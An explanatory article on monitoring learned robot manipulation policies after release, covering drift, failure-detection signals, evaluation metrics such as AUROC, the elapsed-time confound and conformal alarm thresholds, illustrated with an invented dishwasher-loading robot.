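# Monitoring learned robot policies after release: drift, new situations and the limits of continual evaluation

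## What does it mean to monitor a learned robot policy after release?

Monitoring a learned robot policy after release means gathering evidence, while customers use the robot, about whether the policy still performs as it did in its developers' tests. A policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. A learned policy gets its behaviour from data, mostly recordings of people steering a robot through a task, rather than from rules written by an engineer. Developers test the policy in a limited number of rooms with a limited number of objects, and customers then use it in new rooms with new objects. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, argues that more training data narrows this gap but does not close it, because everyday settings vary so much, and keep changing, that any deployed robot will eventually reach a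 situation in which it errs.

Robots of this kind began working in private homes in 2026. The American company Sunday ran its robot Memo in 20 homes that were new to it, without extra training for any of them, according to a Chinese press report, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026). Over several weeks, Memo carried out 121 laundry-folding tasks covering 1,860 garments, and no human operated it remotely for 99.8% of the working time. A year earlier, the trade site SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported a plan for 50 households. The 99.8% figure does not measure how often Memo succeeded, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without a remote operator.

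Tau, another home-robot company, still relies on human operators. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a cleaning humanoid whose every move is streamed to people at the company's headquarters, who control it and collect training data. These operators also monitor the robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progress Probes P²* that running learned policies without continuous supervision will require programs that detect when the robot has gone off course.

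### A robot that loads dishwashers

Our example is an invented home robot that clears the counter and loads the dishwasher. It has two arms, a camera on its head and another on each wrist. Its policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes the input at time *t* as the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The output is an action chunk, a list of *H* future actions from *a*(*t*) to *a*(*t* + *H* − 1).

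The robot rarely executes a whole chunk of predicted actions. In the scheme Agia describes, it executes the first few, drops the rest, takes new images and predicts again. If the dishwasher robot predicts 16 actions and executes 8, each new chunk overlaps the previous one by 8 time steps. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs also use only information from the present moment. The robot may therefore reach for the same mug a fourth time with no record of the first three attempts.

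An episode is one loading of the dishwasher. It starts with the instruction and ends when the dishes are in, the robot fails, or somebody interrupts. An intervention occurs if the owner grabs the arm or a remote operator takes over.

### Why small errors grow

A robot's actions affect what its cameras show next, so one mistake can lead to others. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because getting one wrong doesn't affect the next. Suppose the robot's gripper takes a plate one centimetre too low and the plate tilts. The wrist camera now shows a tilted plate, which is rare in the training data because the people who recorded it gripped plates properly. Because the policy has little training on such images, its next chunk of actions is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again. Agia traces many failures to prediction errors that build up in this way, over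 states that the policy itself brought about.

A small drop in the reliability of each chunk can make many more episodes fail. Suppose an episode takes 60 chunks and succeeds only if every chunk goes right. If each chunk goes right 99.9% of the time, about 94% of episodes succeed. If dimmer light lowers that rate to 99%, only about 55% do. This rough calculation treats chunks as independent, so it overestimates success where one error makes the next more likely, and underestimates it where the robot can recover from an error, for example by picking up a fork it dropped.

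Predicting in chunks reduces the build-up, and Kadam and Parsa describe it as standard in recent VLAs for handling objects. It also makes the robot harder to monitor, because between predictions the robot follows a plan made from an older image. Visible behaviour is also a late sign of failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a widely used open VLA, points out that an episode can begin with reasonable motion, drift after a visual change, and pass the point of recovery before the actions look obviously wrong.

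### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time, relative to the conditions tested, in the surroundings, the hardware, the people or the policy.

What the robot sees can change after release. In winter the kitchen is lit by a yellow lamp at five o'clock, the family buys patterned plates, or someone dusting the robot knocks its head camera a few degrees to the left. Kadam and Parsa report two sets of tests that made such changes on purpose, both built on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which leading models score close to the maximum. In one, changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. In the other, two well-known VLAs that had scored above 90% fell to zero when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions, while a newer one still scored 38% on one group of tasks. These were sudden changes in simulation,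 and Memo's weeks in unfamiliar homes suggest that newer systems tolerate much more. But the tests show that a policy can score almost perfectly before release and still have no margin for such changes.

Mechanical drift can leave the camera images unchanged. For example, when the gripper's rubber pads wear smooth, a command that used to hold a wet glass lets it slip, even though the camera view at the moment of gripping is the same. A joint sensor may also drift slightly out of calibration, so that the robot miscalculates the position of its hand. Memo had no hardware faults in its trial, but the trial lasted only a few weeks, which is little time for parts to wear out.

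The people in a household and their requests change too. A grandmother who uses a wheelchair might move in and phrase things her own way, and Agia lists the wording of instructions among the things VLAs remain highly sensitive to. In one of the LIBERO tests, many models had the opposite fault and largely ignored the instruction. A household that only ever says "load the dishwasher" wouldn't notice this fault until someone said "only the glasses".

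The policy itself also changes when the company updates it. NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoid robots show how much can change under one name. According to Kadam and Parsa, the developers swapped the underlying vision-language model and moved from absolute to relative actions over four releases, and the latest release lengthened the action chunk from 16 steps to 40. The release notes call that version comparable to its predecessor, with better generalisation. Only the first release has a paper, so outsiders cannot check the later evaluations to the same standard. "Comparable" also describes an average, so a new version could handle glasses better and pans worse with the same overall score, leaving some households worse off. Within a day, an update can reach every robot that installs it, whereas a worn pad affects only one.

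Drift also affects the failure monitor, the program that scores a running episode and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Developers generally tune these monitors on episodes from before conditions changed, according to *SAFECAST* (2026), which aims to make them more robust.

### Seconds, days and months

Within an episode, a monitor has seconds to stop the robot before it drops a glass, for example. Agia separates erratic motion, which a monitor should catch quickly, from stalling or wandering off task, where a short delay does little harm.

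Monitoring over days means studying a series of episodes. If a robot used to load the dishwasher successfully 19 times in 20 and now succeeds 17 times in 20, detecting the drop requires a record of how each attempt ended, over many attempts. Memo's trial averaged about six folding tasks per home, far too few to detect a change of that size in any one home. Pooling the homes gives a usable sample but can hide a problem in a single kitchen where the camera got knocked.

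Over months, the operator looks after a fleet of robots running the same or related policies, through a succession of software versions. The operator can count rare accidents and detect differences between groups of people only at this scale, since a single household has too few members to compare.

Success on one time scale can hide a problem on another. Suppose the monitor on the dishwasher robot stops the robot in time whenever a glass slips, and the owner puts the glass in by hand. Nothing breaks, and each episode looks safe on its own. The gripper pads are worn, but this shows only in the number of stops, which rises week by week.

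### Unusual, failing or harmful

Monitoring a learned robot policy after release can mean checking whether the robot's input is unusual, whether it is failing at the task, or whether it is hurting someone or serving some people worse than others. One of these problems occurs without the others more often than one might expect.

A red tablecloth gives the robot an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data, but the robot may still load the dishes well. Agia notes that differences in what the robot observes do not always lead to failure. A robot can also fail on familiar input, for example by freezing in front of a rack it has seen before. It is easy to confuse unfamiliar input with failure in an experiment. If every failing episode in a test has a half-covered camera and every successful one has a clear view, a monitor can score well by detecting the covered camera, even if it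 cannot detect failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* describes this problem.

Monitoring for harm is separate from monitoring for task success or unusual inputs. The robot could load every dish while swinging a bread knife past a toddler, and the task would still be recorded as a success. Unequal treatment can be even harder to notice. In *From Learning to Relearning*, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) examined a published method for steering robots around people, which made the robot keep a larger zone clear around women and never let it come near them. They argued that a guide robot using this method in a shopping mall could lose contact with the women it was guiding. They inferred this from the method's rules and did not observe it in a mall, but such a failure would not have triggered a monitor for unusual inputs.

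The recommendation discussed here, to keep evaluating learned robots after release, comes from this concern with fairness. Hurtado and colleagues proposed that a robot log its own decisions in service, detect behaviour that varies with characteristics such as age or gender, and then relearn. They noted that robots have an advantage here because they already record data such as distances and speeds. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, a survey by Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), turned the idea into general advice to evaluate continuously online and take in new scenarios. Its example is a care robot for the elderly that keeps adapting to feedback from residents and caregivers.

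The advice is sensible, but neither work explains how to make it reliable. Hurtado and colleagues leave the alarm threshold for others to choose and illustrate their scheme with case studies instead of a trial. The survey gives this advice one paragraph in a list of good practices. It also does not discuss a problem with its own example, which is that a robot that adapts every week is no longer quite the same robot that was evaluated the week before.

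### Counting alarms

Judging a failure monitor requires at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of failing episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which it does. Either rate alone is not enough, because a monitor that raises an alarm in every episode detects all failures, and one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Here are ten invented episodes of the dishwasher robot, with the highest score the monitor gave during each. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5.

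| Episode | What happened | Outcome | Highest score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All dishes loaded | Success | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | Plate slips and breaks | Failure | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | All dishes loaded | Success | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | Loaded, with a new red tablecloth in view | Success | 0.70 | Yes |
| 5 | Robot stalls in front of the rack | Failure | 0.30 | No |
| 6 | All dishes loaded | Success | 0.15 | No |
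| 7 | Bowl jams the lower rack | Failure | 0.80 | Yes |
| 8 | Loaded, one mug at the second try | Success | 0.40 | No |
| 9 | Glass dropped | Failure | 0.60 | Yes |
| 10 | All dishes loaded | Success | 0.20 | No |

Four episodes failed and the monitor caught three, a detection rate of 75%. Six succeeded and one of them set off an alarm, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 would also catch the stalled robot, but it would cause a second false alarm, in episode 8.

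AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The broken plate and the jammed bowl each score higher than all six successes, the dropped glass scores higher than five, and the stall scores higher than four. The failure therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

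These numbers don't show how early an alarm came. The usual method, which Agia follows, counts an alarm at any moment of a failing episode as a detection, even if it comes too late to prevent the failure, so researchers also report timing. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), for instance, compares monitors on early detection at equal false-alarm rates.

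The other is how rare failures are. In the table, four episodes in ten are failures. If the same monitor watched a better robot that fails once in 50 episodes, then over 1,000 episodes it would catch 15 of the 20 failures and raise about 163 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. With so many false alarms, an owner might well switch the monitor off. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* reports a measured case of the same effect. Its probe, a small classifier that reads the VLA's internal activity, reached an AUROC of 0.972 at telling the moments shortly before a failure from other moments. It reached only 0.352 on a companion measure that reflects how many of the alarms are correct, where 1 is again perfect.

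## Which signals show that a robot is failing at its task?

The main choice in designing a failure monitor is what its score measures. On the dishwasher robot, the score could measure how unusual the camera images are, what the policy computes internally, how the planned movements change, or how far a separate model estimates the loading has progressed. Each option catches some failures and misses others. Some monitors learn from successful episodes alone, while others also need recorded failures, which developers can collect only by letting robots fail.

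### Unfamiliar inputs and scattered plans

A novelty score measures how far the current input lies from the training data. The monitor can compute it from the camera images or from the policy's features, the lists of numbers its neural network computes between input and output. In random network distillation, for example, developers train a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on the training images. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar images, so its error measures novelty. FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), compares novelty scores with scores for jerky or inconsistent actions, and needs data only from successful episodes. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues note in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) that a learned model of which features are typical performed best in that comparison.

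Many current policies produce actions by refining random noise (diffusion or flow matching), so one image can lead to several different chunks. A monitor can sample, say, 32 chunks from the same image. If they scatter instead of all putting the plate in the same slot, the policy may be unable to handle the situation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), introduced FIPER, which combines random network distillation with the entropy, or spread, of the sampled chunks and needs no examples of failure for training. But the samples can also scatter when a rack has two free slots and either would do. Sampling also takes time. Liu, Qing and colleagues report in *ReAP* (2026) that one call of a VLA took 67 milliseconds alone and 225 with FIPER.

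Because successive chunks overlap, samples can also show whether a policy's plan stays consistent. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel. One part of it, STAC, detects erratic behaviour by sampling many chunks at each of two successive predictions and measuring how much the two sets differ over the time steps they share. To catch a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, Sentinel adds a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about the video so far. Agia says the approach needs neither failure data nor task-specific supervision.

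### VLA-FAIL step by step

VLA-FAIL combines a novelty score, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, with a score for the consistency of successive action chunks. It needs neither repeated sampling nor failed episodes.

The distance uses the features just before the policy's last layer. Each action in the chunk has its own list of features, 1,024 numbers long in these tests, and the last layer converts each list into an action. Because the policy starts from random noise, the features would vary even if the image stayed the same. The monitor therefore draws one noise sample, keeps it for good, and takes the features at the very start of the refinement, where the policy expects pure noise. One pass over the training data then gives, for each position *s* in the chunk, the average feature list *μ*(*s*) and the covariance matrix *Σ*(*s*), which records how much the features vary and how they vary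 together. During an episode, with current features *f*(*s*), the score is:

max over *s* of [*f*(*s*) − *μ*(*s*)]ᵀ [*Σ*(*s*) + *λI*]⁻¹ [*f*(*s*) − *μ*(*s*)]

The tiny term *λI* only keeps the matrix invertible. The covariance weights each deviation by how unusual it is. If features vary independently, a shift of 0.3 adds 9 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.09 for one with a standard deviation of 1.

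The consistency score needs a single chunk per prediction. A chunk has *H* actions, of which the robot executes *R*, so *H* − *R* overlap with the next chunk. Write *a*(*i*, *d*) for the gripper's planned position at step *i* in direction *d*, where *D* = 3 directions:

*ŝ* = (1/*D*) Σ over *d* of { mean over *i* of |*a*_old(*R* + *i*, *d*) − *a*_new(*i*, *d*)| } / *v*(*d*)

Here *v*(*d*), a proxy for speed, is the difference between the largest and smallest positions in the overlapping part of the new chunk. It has a set minimum so that sensor noise does not produce huge scores when the robot stands still.

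Suppose the dishwasher robot is lowering a plate. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only the gripper's height and use chunks of six heights, of which the robot executes three.

| Overlapping step | Old plan | New plan, steady | New plan, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 | 8 cm | 9 cm | 12 cm |
| 3 | 6 cm | 7 cm | 14 cm |

The steady plan differs from the old one by 0, 1 and 1 cm, an average of 0.67 cm. It covers 3 cm, so its score is 0.67 / 3 = 0.22. The erratic plan differs by 0, 4 and 8 cm, an average of 4 cm. It covers 4 cm, so its score is 4 / 4 = 1.0. Dividing by the distance covered makes the same difference count for more in slow, precise work. An average difference of 1 cm scores 0.05 when the new plan covers 20 cm, but 0.5 when it covers 2 cm.

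A robot that is doing well still changes its plan now and then, so VLA-FAIL smooths the score to prevent false alarms: *s*(*t*) = 0.9 *s*(*t* − 1) + 0.1 *ŝ*(*t*). Starting from 0.2, one erratic chunk with a score of 1.0 raises the smoothed score only to 0.28. The smoothing also delays detection, because even if every further chunk scores 1.0, the smoothed score doesn't pass a threshold of 0.5 until the fifth erratic chunk.

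The monitor raises the alarm when either score reaches its own threshold, which conformal prediction sets from successful episodes.

### Where each half of VLA-FAIL wins

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion. They ran six tasks on a real robot. Blocks and Stack T require precision, the demonstrations for Cups show several ways of doing the task, Kitchen and Drawer have many stages, and Mixer depends on the instruction. They report roughly 80 runs per task, but for π0.5 they list between 72 (Kitchen) and 235 (Cups). They deliberately used unfamiliar set-ups in many runs, so failures were common. A larger test used LIBERO-Plus, a version of the simulated LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting and objects.

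The table gives the results for π0.5 on the real robot as the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the area is the average precision over all detection rates (recall). A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the fraction of episodes that failed.

| Task | Episodes that failed | Chunk consistency | Feature distance | Both combined |
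|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 44% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 28% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 53% | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 68% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 36% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The consistency signal worked well when a lost robot made fast, jerky movements, as in Blocks and Kitchen. Feature distance tended to detect more failures when the robot kept retrying the same movement or fell back on a default movement that did not fit the scene. It also tended to detect failures earlier because it needs no smoothing.

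The team concludes that only the combination works well on nearly all tasks, but the results for π0.5 support this only weakly. With that policy, consistency alone clearly beats the combination on three tasks and loses by at most 0.06 on the other three. On LIBERO-Plus, consistency alone is slightly more accurate for both VLAs. The combination's main advantage is faster detection, mostly with X-VLA. On a LIBERO-Plus measure that merges precision and delay, where lower is better, the combination scored 0.18 with X-VLA, against 0.27 for consistency alone.

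Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold catches more failures, but it also combines the false alarms of both scores. On the Drawer task with π0.5, consistency alone detected 50% of failures and raised false alarms in 25% of successful episodes. Feature distance alone detected 61%, with 12% false alarms. Together they detected 69%, with 33% false alarms. The exact rates are uncertain because the thresholds came from only 20 successful episodes, but an either-or rule always raises at least as many false alarms as the worse score alone.

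Neither score reliably detects a robot that stops with high confidence or ignores its instruction, because the features and plans can both look normal. The dishwasher robot that freezes in front of a familiar rack could be an example.

### Does a failing robot move erratically?

Erratic plans are not a reliable sign of failure for every policy and task. Sentinel's STAC, which measures how erratic a robot's plans are, ranked X-VLA's failures almost perfectly in the LIBERO-Plus tests. However, it scored 0.45 for π0.5 in those tests and only 0.18 for X-VLA on the real Drawer task.

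Part of the explanation may be how a policy generates its actions. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, examined only the commands on their way to the motors, which an outsider can do without access to the policy. The study used three simulated policies, all far smaller than π0.5. VQ-BeT chooses actions from a learned set of codes, Diffusion Policy refines noise, and ACT predicts smooth chunks. The first two pushed a T-shaped block into place, with 100 episodes each in this analysis, and ACT passed a cube between two arms in 50. These are the AUROC values for predicting failure:

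| Measured over the episode | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk, the abruptness of changes in acceleration | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Breaches of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT jumps from one code to another, which shows up as jerk. Diffusion Policy refines its actions gradually, which smooths out such jumps, so it can fail while moving smoothly. Reversals of direction signalled failure for all three policies, presumably because a robot that moves back and forth is making no progress. Gupta calls speed checks the most common safety mechanism in VLA deployment code. They may well prevent injuries, but here they gave almost no information about failure. With Diffusion Policy, successful episodes had slightly more speed-limit breaches than failed ones because they involved larger movements.

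Gupta scored whole episodes after they had ended, so the reversal figures do not show how early an alarm could come. ACT was also tested on a different task, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the policy from that of the task. The study did not test OpenVLA or the π0 family, on which most of the monitors here were built.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Novelty scores are useful for detecting failure only if robots tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitors that keep learning after release, reports tests of a small VLA in a simulated kitchen. The VLA failed in 12% of episodes under normal conditions, 15% with blue walls, which alter the camera images, and 38% when the friction of the gripper's fingers was cut to 3% of normal, which the images do not show. A monitor that compares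 only images with the training data would therefore flag the blue walls but miss the reduced friction, at least until its effects became visible. The researchers chose the wall colour because it did little harm and tuned the friction to cause failures, so the example does not show how common such cases are in real homes.

Failure is harder to tell from unfamiliarity on new tasks, because every episode is unfamiliar, including the successful ones. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. Guessing gives 0.5. A Mahalanobis novelty score for OpenVLA reached 0.67 on tasks for which it had data and 0.51 on new ones. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the best score from FAIL-Detect fell from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.63 when the tasks were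 new, but FIPER's measure of scattered samples scored 0.79 on all tasks together and 0.84 on new ones.

Novelty can still be a good sign of failure, because a robot that goes wrong often ends up in positions that are missing from its training data. In the kitchen tests of Jadhav and colleagues, a novelty score on the policy's features ranked failures better than any other monitor in their main comparison, with an AUROC of 0.81. On a set of longer tasks, its AUROC was 0.66, lower than that of most other monitors.

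### Reading failure and progress from inside the policy

Developers who have recordings of failures can train a monitor to recognise failure directly. *SAFE*, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), does this with a probe on the VLA's last-layer features. One probe covers many tasks and learns from both successes and failures. Each recorded episode has only one label, success or failure, so SAFE applies it to every moment of the episode. Park and colleagues object that this mislabels a lot of normal behaviour. For example, a robot putting a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot perfectly but miss the bowl, and the training would count the grasp as a failure too.

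The Hide-and-Seek monitor uses the same episode labels but compares peak scores. For one failed and one successful episode, the training penalty is the larger of zero and *m* − (highest score in the failure) + (highest score in the success), where *m* is a chosen margin. With *m* = 1 and peaks of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.7, and training reduces it by raising the peak in the failure or lowering the one in the success. Nobody has to mark when the failure began. A second penalty pushes the failed episode's average score after its sharpest rise above the average before it.

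On new LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for the better version of SAFE. On a real arm handling cubes in tasks new to the monitor, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.91 and SAFE scored 0.80. SAFE was slightly ahead on the cube tasks used for training, with 0.99 against 0.97. Hide-and-Seek's advantage is mainly on new tasks, which matter most for a household robot.

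Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate the robot's progress, which requires no failure data. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time remaining, and fit a linear probe that predicts this fraction from the VLA's features. During an episode, the score is the predicted fraction minus the expected one, 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the time elapsed and *T* is the average length of a success. Suppose putting away a pan takes 60 seconds on average. After 45 seconds, a quarter of the time should remain. If the probe predicts 0.6, the score is 0.35, which means the robot is behind schedule.

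This simple probe nearly matched SAFE. It trained on 300 successful demonstrations and had an AUROC of 0.91 on 600 simulated episodes, while SAFE, which also trained on 300 failures, had 0.93. Both scored 0.90 on new tasks. On a real arm, the team scored the probe moment by moment on 20 episodes per task, and its AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26, far worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. The team suggests that beans can spill by chance while the robot's actions look normal, and that the spill fills only a small part of the image. But the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when it had trained only on other tasks, so with 20 episodes these figures are too unstable to support much of an explanation.

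### The elapsed-time trap

The progress score depends directly on elapsed time. If the 60-second task has been running for 90 seconds, the expected fraction remaining is 1 − 90/60 = −0.5, so even a probe estimate of zero, meaning that the task is finished, gives a score of 0.5. Any episode that runs long therefore gets a high score, regardless of the features. Failing episodes usually run long because the robot keeps trying until it reaches the time limit.

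Jadhav and colleagues show that elapsed time alone can score well as a failure signal. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which every failure ran to the time limit, a score based only on elapsed time flagged every failure at a false-alarm rate of 0.101. That is excellent by the usual measures, but the score carries no information about failure beyond how long the attempt has taken. If a robot broke a glass in a kitchen, the alarm would come long afterward.

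One remedy is to compare episodes of the same task only up to the length of the shortest success. If the quickest success took three minutes, only the monitor's scores from the first three minutes of each episode count. A monitor that uses only elapsed time then gives every episode the same score, and its AUROC on LIBERO-Spatial was exactly 0.500. Comparing within a task also prevents a monitor from raising its AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard.

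A score that ignores elapsed time can also look better than it is when failed runs last longer than successful ones. A useless monitor whose score spikes by chance in 1% of time steps would raise a false alarm in 63% of successful runs lasting 100 steps, but would "detect" 95% of failed runs lasting 300 steps. Cutting all runs to the same length removes this advantage too, but the monitor then gets no credit for detecting failures that happen late, such as a glass dropped just before the door closes.

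Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare their probe with a plain timer, so it is unclear how much of its 0.91 score comes from tracking elapsed time. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe had detected no failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. A timer would produce this pattern, but so would failures that happen late. Monitors generally score lower under the cut. SAFE's probe scored between 0.60 and 0.80 in the simulations of Jadhav and colleagues, but these also changed the conditions after training, so the cut is not the only reason for the lower scores.

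Seligmann and colleagues handle the problem differently when they measure delay. They count a missed failure as detected at the time limit, because a timer would catch it then, so a monitor shortens its measured delay only by detecting failures before the timer would.

### Separate models that judge or forecast

A monitor can also be a separate model that doesn't use the policy's internals. Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, estimates from video how far a task has progressed. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, its progress estimate had an AUROC of 0.78 without further training and 0.92 after further training on the tasks being tested, including failed attempts. Each estimate took about half a second, many thousands of times longer than the linear probe. VLMs that answer questions about the video are slower still. The one Park and colleagues tried took 2.3 seconds per judgement,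 which is too slow to keep a slipping glass from falling.

All the monitors so far assess what has already happened or what the policy is now computing. ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, adds a forecast. In the first stage of training, a detector learns to estimate risk from camera images of successful and failed episodes. In the second, a predictor learns to use the current image and the policy's proposed chunk of actions to estimate the detector's internal summary of the scene after the robot has carried out the chunk. The detector then estimates the risk from this predicted summary. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high, so it can flag a movement before the robot makes it.

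To check whether ReAP's predictor uses the proposed actions, the team swapped each chunk of actions for one from another episode of the same task. A score that rewards both correct and early alarms fell from 0.68 to 0.62. When they trained the predictor with blank actions, the score fell to 0.52. ReAP beat all other monitors on this score in four simulated settings and in two of three tasks on a real robot, while SAFE was ahead on the third, folding cloth. ReAP's lead comes more from earlier alarms than from accuracy. With OpenVLA, FIPER had better balanced accuracy, 0.81 against ReAP's 0.77, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through a failing episode, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting missed failures as 100%.

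The concern about elapsed time also applies to ReAP. During training, the target risk for a failed episode rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This means nobody has to mark when the failure began, but it also rewards the detector for recognising any visual sign that an episode has gone on for a long time.

A forecast is most useful if the robot can act on it. In *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a separate model can reject a proposed chunk of actions and have the policy draw another. Average success on LIBERO rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. The gain may not carry over to leading VLAs, which propose fewer bad chunks on those tasks. Checking one chunk took about 184 milliseconds.

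### Choosing among the monitors of 2026

The newer monitors differ most in what they require. The times below come from different machines and show only the order of magnitude.

| Monitor | Based on | Needs failed episodes | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | Features, successive chunks | No | 1–3 ms per prediction |
| Hide-and-Seek | Features over time | Yes | 1 ms per step |
| Progress Probes | Features, elapsed time | No | 0.03 ms per prediction |
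| ReAP | Images, proposed chunk | Yes | 14 ms per proposed chunk |
| Gupta's motion measures | Motor commands | No | 0.01 ms per step |

Accuracy is much harder to compare. Each team finds that its own monitor does well, and results for the same older monitor vary from team to team. For the better version of SAFE with π0 on LIBERO, Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on familiar tasks. With OpenVLA on the same benchmark, they report 0.82 and 0.69 respectively. This gap is larger than most of the improvements reported for new monitors. It could arise because each team recorded its own episodes or because they averaged over different threshold settings. A company choosing a monitor for a dishwasher robot would have to test the candidates, including a plain timer, on its own recorded episodes.

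## When should an alarm sound, and what does its guarantee cover?

The developers of a failure monitor must choose how high its score may go before an alarm sounds. Most of the monitors described above set this threshold with conformal prediction, which uses scores from past episodes to bound an error rate, usually the false-alarm rate. The method assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but its bound holds only on average.

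### A threshold from successful episodes

Split conformal prediction needs successful episodes that the developers did not use to train the monitor. They take the peak score of each of these *n* episodes and choose a target false-alarm rate *α*. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest peak, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the developers of the dishwasher robot have 19 successful episodes and accept false alarms in 10% of successes. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest peak.

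This works because, if the next successful episode resembles the other 19, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking from lowest to highest. Only place 19 or 20 causes a false alarm, so the chance of one is 2/20, or 10%. The argument holds even if the score is useless for detecting failures.

With five episodes, *k* = ⌈6 × 0.9⌉ = 6, but there is no sixth peak, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. Using the highest of the five peaks as the threshold would miss the 10% target, because the next success has a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. A 10% target needs at least nine successful episodes, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Some developers skip the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a monitor that tracks the objects in a scene, uses the plain percentile and treats its error level as approximate. With ten episodes,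 the plain 90th percentile is the ninth peak, and the next success has a 2/11 (18%) chance of exceeding it.

The rule uses peaks because one false alarm is enough to interrupt an episode, and even rare spikes add up over many time steps. The steps also aren't independent, since successive camera images are nearly the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) handles this by reducing each episode to one number, so that only whole episodes have to resemble one another. Agia gives the same kind of guarantee, which covers a false alarm at any point in a new successful episode.

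The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the developers might have recorded. With an unlucky set, the threshold comes out too low. There is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20%, which happens when at most one of the 19 peaks falls in the top fifth of all possible peaks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* shows this spread for its probe, VLA-TuG, in 14 simulated runs. With a 10% target, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks averaged 9.3%, but only eight of the 14 runs met the target. Some of that spread is noise from small test sets.

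### When new episodes stop resembling the old

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 episodes is equally likely. If someone shuffled the recordings, nothing in them should reveal which came last.

Drift breaks this condition. When a yellow lamp replaces daylight in winter, successful episodes may score higher than they did during calibration, and more than 10% of them may set off an alarm. Ward and colleagues list operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as other causes, and they recommend adapting or refitting thresholds in long deployments. A policy update can break the condition immediately, because the monitor then reads features from a different network than the one used to choose the threshold. Poor sampling can break it before release. If the developers recorded all 19 episodes on one afternoon with the same plates, the threshold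 reflects only those conditions.

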